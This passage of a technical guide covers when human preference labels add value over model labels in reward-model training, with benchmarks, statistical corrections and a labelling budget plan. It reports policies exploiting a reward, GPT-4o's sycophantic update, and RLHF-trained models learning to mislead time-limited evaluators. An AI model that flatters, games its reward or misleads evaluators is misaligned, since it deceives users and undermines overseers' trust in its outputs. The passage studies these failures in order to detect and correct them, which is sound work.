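| The copy's scores and new judgements from the reference model, on the same recent rollouts | The two agree less and less | $e_{\text{copy}}$: the policy has left the range where the copy is accurate |
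| An independent measure of quality, from people or a program that checks answers | It falls or stalls while the reference model's judgements keep improving | $e_{\text{ref}}$: the reference model itself is wrong |
| Length, repetition and the share of answers at the length limit | They move far from the reference model's own figures on the same prompts | The policy is exploiting the reward |
| Similarity between answers to the same prompt | A sharp rise | The policy is settling on a few high-scoring patterns |
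| Accuracy with one attempt and with many | The first rises while the second falls | Training is narrowing what the policy can do |

In on-policy distillation, it also helps to log the tokens with the largest disagreement separately. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* that the teacher and student nearly agreed on more than 90% of tokens. Training only on tokens to which the teacher gave at least 2.2 times the student's probability, fewer than 1.5% of the total, worked as well as training on all of them (64.5 against 64.1 on average). An average over all tokens can therefore look excellent even when disagreement on the few that matter has not changed.

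Thresholds should be relative to the reference model. Stopping training when more than 10% of answers reached the length limit would have ended even Cui and colleagues' good run early. A threshold of three times the teacher's rate would have stopped only the bad run.

The developer should use the independent measure to decide when to stop training, and should fix the stopping rule in advance. Suppose each saved checkpoint is tested on 500 questions and gets about 60% right. The standard error is then 2.2 points, so a fall of two points could easily be chance. A reasonable rule is to stop when the score stays below its best for three checks in a row, or immediately if it falls by more than six points, and then return to the best checkpoint. Picking the best of many checkpoints slightly inflates its score, so the final score should come from new questions.

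The remedy depends on which error caused the fall. If the copy no longer agrees with the reference model, the developer can have the reference model label recent rollouts and retrain the copy on those labels. Retraining also prevented the runaway length seen with a frozen discriminator. If the reference model's judgements are wrong, more of its labels will only reproduce the error, so the correction has to come from another source.

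## Measuring what human judgements add and deciding where to keep them

When a reference model's judgements are wrong, the correction usually has to come from people. But human labels cost far more than model labels, and people also make mistakes, so a developer needs to know where human labels add something the model's cannot. One way to find out is to have two people and the model judge the same pairs of responses. If the people agree with each other more often than the model agrees with them, they are probably picking up something the model misses.

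### Where models match people and where they don't

| Task | Model agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Lee and colleagues) | 78% | 73–77% |
| Chat, ties allowed (Cui and colleagues) | 59–61% | 55–58% |
| AI safety research proposals (Baig and colleagues) | 60% | 77% |

PaLM 2 Large and GPT-4, the judges in the first two rows, each agreed with a person about as often as a second person did. For pairs like these, an extra human label adds little beyond what a model label would. On the research proposals from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 17 points below a second person, although it is a far stronger model than the other two.

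Agreement rates don't show whether two people disagree because one of them was careless or because they want different things. If they want different things, their labels contain information that no single judge's label does.

### Research judgement

TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) uses 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in response to 45 questions. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence after the discussion. Scores from researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

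Nineteen models scored between about 41% and 60%. With 92 pairs, the standard error for a model that guesses is 5.2 points, so if all nineteen were guessing independently, we would expect the best to score close to 60%. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that even Fable 5 can do the task. The rise in its accuracy with reasoning effort, from 48% to 60%, is better evidence. The other eighteen models scored within two standard errors of chance.

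Fable 5 seems to be least accurate where errors would most harm a reward model, because preference labels for a reward model nearly always compare answers to the same prompt. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

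Baig and colleagues found one reason for this. Their instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models did so anyway. The models based 42% of their written justifications on the question for same-question pairs, and 5% for the others. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points.

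The human labels needed a lot of work before they improved. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, which is close to a coin flip. Baig and colleagues report 68% agreement for their improved procedure, but this covers only strongly confident judgements made after discussion. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49%, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement among strongly confident judgements rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after, but with 76 comparisons before and 65 after, this difference could be due to chance.

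The schedule implies about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each of the 92 pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* still objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models had no web search. More time might raise both scores.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) shows a different failure that a developer could easily miss, in which a model approves nearly everything. It tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, with experts' judgements as the standard. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3, an older open model with 70 billion parameters, recognised every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but recognised only 74.4% of the sound ones. Without the experts' labels, the developer would have no way to choose between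 the two prompts.

People can also set a standard by doing a task instead of judging it. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems design experiments, recruited 24 experts to attempt its tasks under fixed limits on compute and time. At least two experts attempted each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading, and the best attempt set the standard. If an experiment can settle which answer is better, its result is a better label than anyone's opinion. So a developer should not assume that a task needs human labels just because it is difficult or experts do it.

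### What a copied label leaves out

A single judge cannot record disagreement between groups. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues asked language models questions from American surveys and found that one OpenAI model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Current models may do better, but a judge that returns one verdict per pair still reports the majority's view as if everyone held it.

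Suppose 70% of users choose answer A nine times out of ten, while the other 30% choose it two times out of ten. A then wins 69% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.80 points higher than the alternative. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, so the policy almost always gives the answer that a large minority dislikes.

Human labels have the same effect if the developer pools them. But a human label can come with a record of who gave it, so the developer can learn a separate score for each group, or at least find out that the groups differ. PRISM, a dataset that Liu, Shi and Sun use as their running example, collects feedback from people in many countries and links it to information about them. A model can imitate different users, but the developer still needs people to confirm that the imitation is accurate.

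A copied label also reflects what the reference model learned in training, which may be out of date. In one PRISM comparison, a user asked who the president of South Africa was and preferred the answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa to one that named Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. A judge with outdated knowledge would choose the Zuma answer. Web search would fix that error, but it helps less with predicting how people will react to something new.

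*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of prediction by giving six models the research literature up to 2025 and comparing more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models predicted the broad directions but fell well short on the specific ideas. A proposal that matches no published paper may still be good, so experts also compared unmatched proposals with human papers that the models had not predicted, without knowing the source of each. They rated the models' proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. This comparison favours the human papers, because they describe work that someone has already carried out.

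Finally, a person can supply a check that does not share the judge's errors. In the earlier example, two models are each wrong on 20% of pairs and both wrong on 12%, so the second model catches only 40% of the first one's errors. A person who is right 75% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the first model's, catches 75% of them. The person is less accurate than the second model but catches nearly twice as many of the first model's errors. The person also raises more false alarms, because the first model was right on 57% of the pairs the person flags, compared with 50% of the pairs the second model flags.

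The advantage disappears if the person relies on a model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), annotators could consult leading language models as long as they made the final judgement themselves. This probably made individual labels more accurate, but it also meant that the models' errors could enter the human data. *TasteVal* barred its experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. A developer who wants an independent check should similarly bar annotators from using AI on at least part of the sample.

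### When human ratings make the reward worse

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) analysed existing human preference data and found that annotators were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models trained on human choices sometimes ranked a convincing answer that endorsed the user's mistake above a correct one.

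In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025), OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

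But human judgement also caught the problem. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The automatic tests and a small user trial looked good, and OpenAI launched the update. Quick ratings from a great many people outweighed the testers' careful impressions, which turned out to be right. The way a developer asks for human judgements can matter more than the number it collects.

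People also miss errors, and training can make a policy's errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using evaluators who had limited time. Training on human feedback made the policy more convincing but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems.

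Training a reward model on another model's judgements is not safer by default, because most judge models learned from human ratings and may favour flattery too. The failures of human ratings are a reason to avoid asking people whether they like an answer when the developer wants to know whether it is correct.

### Written principles or more comparisons

One response is to take human input as written principles instead of clicks on preferred answers, as *Constitutional AI* did for harmlessness. Principles state what people want after some thought, and others can read, object to and change them, whereas clicks record what pleased someone at the time. A developer who dislikes the result of training on clicks has to work out what the clicks had in common.

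The GPT-4o case partly supports this argument. OpenAI's published rules for its models already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and that instruction was a better guide than the ratings. But it did not prevent the failure, because OpenAI was not testing for sycophancy before the launch.

TASTE provides more direct evidence, since the models focused on the question despite being instructed not to. The instructions were still useful, because most models did worse when they had neither the instructions nor examples of the researchers' choices. But models tended to extract crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

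Principles are better for deciding what the reward should favour, including where groups disagree and someone has to decide. Comparisons are better for checking whether the judge applies a principle as intended. A few hundred careful comparisons are enough for that check, so principles are the cheaper input for most tasks. Principles are less useful for research proposals, because experts find it hard to state what makes one proposal better than another.

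### How much 100 human labels are worth

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer one style of answer to another, and the model's labels misstate the share by 5 percentage points. More model labels reduce the random error but leave the 5 points. With $n$ independent human labels, the standard error is at most

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 0.05 when $n = 100$. So 100 human labels estimate the share about as well as any number of model labels, and 400 do so twice as well. If the bias is 2 points, it takes 625 human labels to match the model, and if it is 10 points, 25 are enough. At Lambert's prices of $1 to more than $10 per label, 100 labels cost from $100 to somewhat over $1,000.

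The calculation covers only one number. A reward model has to learn preferences for many kinds of prompts and answers, and checking 50 kinds separately to the same accuracy takes 5,000 labels. Human labels are therefore a good way to measure a judge's bias, but using them to replace the judge is expensive.

The labels should also come from many people. Suppose individuals' own shares vary around the average with a standard deviation of 10 points. One label from each of 100 people gives a standard error of 5 points, while 20 labels from each of five people give 6.6. This calculation assumes that the human labels are unbiased. If annotators reward flattery, adding more annotators makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove that bias.

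### Correcting model labels with a small human sample

A developer can combine human and model judgements through prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces to 2023 work by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The model labels every pair, people label a small random sample of the same pairs, and the difference between their labels on that sample estimates the model's bias.

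Suppose the judge picks the bulleted answer in 78% of 10,000 pairs. People also label 400 of those pairs, and on these the judge picks the bulleted answer 77% of the time, while people pick it 69% of the time. The judge's bias is therefore about 8 percentage points, and subtracting it from 78% gives a corrected share of 70%. If the judge and the people agree on 80% of the 400 pairs, the standard error of the correction is 2.2 percentage points.

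How much the model labels add depends on how often they agree with people. A later version of the method gives the model labels less weight when they are less informative. In the simplest case, where each answer wins half the time and model labels are unlimited, a judge that agrees with people at rate $a$ multiplies the value of each human label by

$$\frac{1}{1-(2a-1)^2}.$$

| Agreement with people | 100 human labels are worth |
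|---|---|
| 60% (the best result on *TASTE*) | 104 |
| 70% | 119 |
| 78% (summaries in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*) | 146 |
| 90% | 278 |

Even a fairly good judge saves only about a third of the human labels needed for an unbiased estimate, and for research proposals the model labels add almost nothing. The reweighting matters for weak judges because, if the developer subtracts the bias but gives the model labels full weight, a judge with 70% agreement makes 100 human labels only as informative as 83 would be on their own.

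The same idea works in training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, point out that adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels does not in general remove the bias. With 1,000 human labels and 100,000 AI labels that are off by 5 points, the pooled data are still off by 4.95. Their method instead has the judge label the human pairs too, and subtracts the difference in loss. For direct preference optimisation, the corrected loss is

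$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI pairs}} \ell(\Delta,\hat Z)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human pairs}} w\,\big[\ell(\Delta,\hat Z)-\ell(\Delta,Z)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the implicit rewards of answers A and B, $Z$ is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise, $\hat Z$ is the judge's choice, and $\ell$ is the usual loss. The weight $w$ allows for human pairs that come from a different model than the AI pairs.

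With this loss, the term in square brackets simplifies to $(Z-\hat Z)\,\Delta$. Pairs on which the judge and the person agree therefore contribute nothing to the correction. Where they disagree, the correction pushes the gap towards the person's choice with constant force. A large network could memorise the disputed pairs and keep widening their gaps, which would lower the loss without limit, so training has to stop before that happens.

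The weights are another practical difficulty because they multiply probability ratios over whole answers. If one model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the other model does, that answer alone contributes a factor of about 17,000. A developer can avoid this problem by drawing the human pairs from the same model as the AI pairs, which makes every weight 1.

In Xia and colleagues' experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, this correction worked better than simply mixing the labels. It worked nearly as well as training on all the available clean labels, though in some tests a model replaced the human labellers. They also propose a version that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model.

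### Sending the right pairs to people

Random sampling is best for measuring bias, but it wastes human effort when the goal is to fix individual labels. Suppose a model judge is right on 95% of easy pairs, which make up 70% of the data, and on 60% of hard ones, for 84.5% overall. People are right on 80% of both kinds. Having people relabel a random 1,000 of 10,000 pairs would reduce the number of correct labels by about 45, while having them relabel 1,000 hard pairs would increase it by about 200.

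Having people relabel pairs improves the labels only to the extent that people are more accurate than the model, and they aren't necessarily more accurate on hard pairs. If people are right on 62% of the hard pairs and the model on about 60%, relabelling 1,000 of them gives a net gain of about 20 correct labels.

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a router on this principle in *Hybrid Preferences*. They collected both human and model labels for about 10,000 pairs, then trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on any mixture of the two. The router picks the mixture with the highest predicted performance. Reward models trained on that mixture scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench, a standard test set, than those trained on either source alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns, perhaps because people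 also struggle with the hardest prompts.

The gain may be smaller in practice. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that improvements on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably carry over to other tests. Miranda and colleagues gained only 2–3% when they used the reward models to pick the best of several answers. The router needs thousands of pairs with both human and model labels before it can reduce human labelling, so it suits a developer who will label data repeatedly.

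Dividing the work by subject, as *Constitutional AI* did, is simpler, since a developer can do it with a small pilot and no router.

However, routing conflicts with the statistical correction. Most prediction-powered methods assume that earlier answers do not influence which pairs people label next. If people see only the hard pairs, the judge's average error on those pairs will overstate its error on the rest. The developer needs to either estimate bias from a separate random sample or record each pair's chance of being sent to a person and weight the labels accordingly.

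### Using human labels to guide model labels at scale

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues used human labels mainly to direct other models. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million, with human annotation only in the first stage. That stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. Each round had three steps:

1. They trained a reward model on model-labelled pairs and tested it on human-labelled ones.
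2. For each human-labelled pair, they retrieved similar unlabelled pairs. A pair that the reward model got wrong brought in eight, and one that it got right with 90% confidence brought in one.
3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and the developers combined their verdicts.

Each human label that exposes a mistake therefore leads to eight model labels where the reward model is weak. This gives each human label more influence than correction or routing does, but the eight labels are only as good as the models that produce them. The method also finds weaknesses by comparing the reward model with human labels, which is safer than relying on the judge's own uncertainty, because a biased judge may be confident.

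The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model, built on Qwen3, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the new model agreed with people 70.6% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the earlier model and 67.7% for GPT-4o as a judge. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that both the human annotation and the human examples in the prompts mattered in their ablations. But the new model also started from a newer network and had far more data, so dividing the whole gain by the number of human labels would overstate what each label added.

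The second stage used no new human labels. It kept existing pairs without relabelling them when the reward model confidently agreed with their labels. This saves much work and removes many random errors, but it cannot remove a bias that the old labels and the reward model share, because they agree on the pairs that the bias affects.

POLAR's human-ranked stage is a further way to add people late, after the reward model has learned to recognise authorship without them.

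### Allocating a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has $10,000 for human labels at $5 a pair, which buys 2,000. The following split is a starting point for a project with about five kinds of task:

1. **Set aside 400 labels for the final test.** They should compare the finished policy's answers with the starting policy's on new prompts, and nobody should use them for training or for choosing a prompt. The standard error is about 2.5 points.
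2. **Spend 600 on a pilot.** Two people label the same 60 pairs for each kind of task, without help from a model. They record their confidence, and the developer records who gave each label. Sixty pairs can reveal a gap as large as the one on *TASTE*, but not one of 5 points.
3. **Write the principles and test them on the pilot pairs.** The developer revises the judging prompt on half of the pairs and checks it on the other half. This costs no extra labels and may close some of the gaps.
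4. **Spend 500 according to what the pilot shows.** If the model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, about 100 randomly chosen pairs are enough to estimate its bias on that task. If people agree with each other much more than the model agrees with them, the remaining labels should go there, and the developer should leave the model's labels for that task out of training. If people barely agree with one another, more labels of the same kind will be mostly noise. The developer should first check whether the disagreement follows groups of users, in which case a principle has to settle it, or comes from careless reading.
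5. **Keep 500 for answers the policy writes during training.** Five rounds of 100 pairs each have a standard error of 5 points, so a single round can reveal only a large drop in quality. Disagreements between people and the reference model on these pairs also show where the policy has started to exploit the reference model's errors.

The split changes when labels require experts. At $100 an hour, labels made as carefully as those in *TASTE* would cost nearly $100 each, so the whole budget would buy about 100 labels. That is enough to test a judge but not to train a reward model. The developer should spend the budget on testing whether the model's labels are better than chance and, if they are not, leave that task out of the copied reward.
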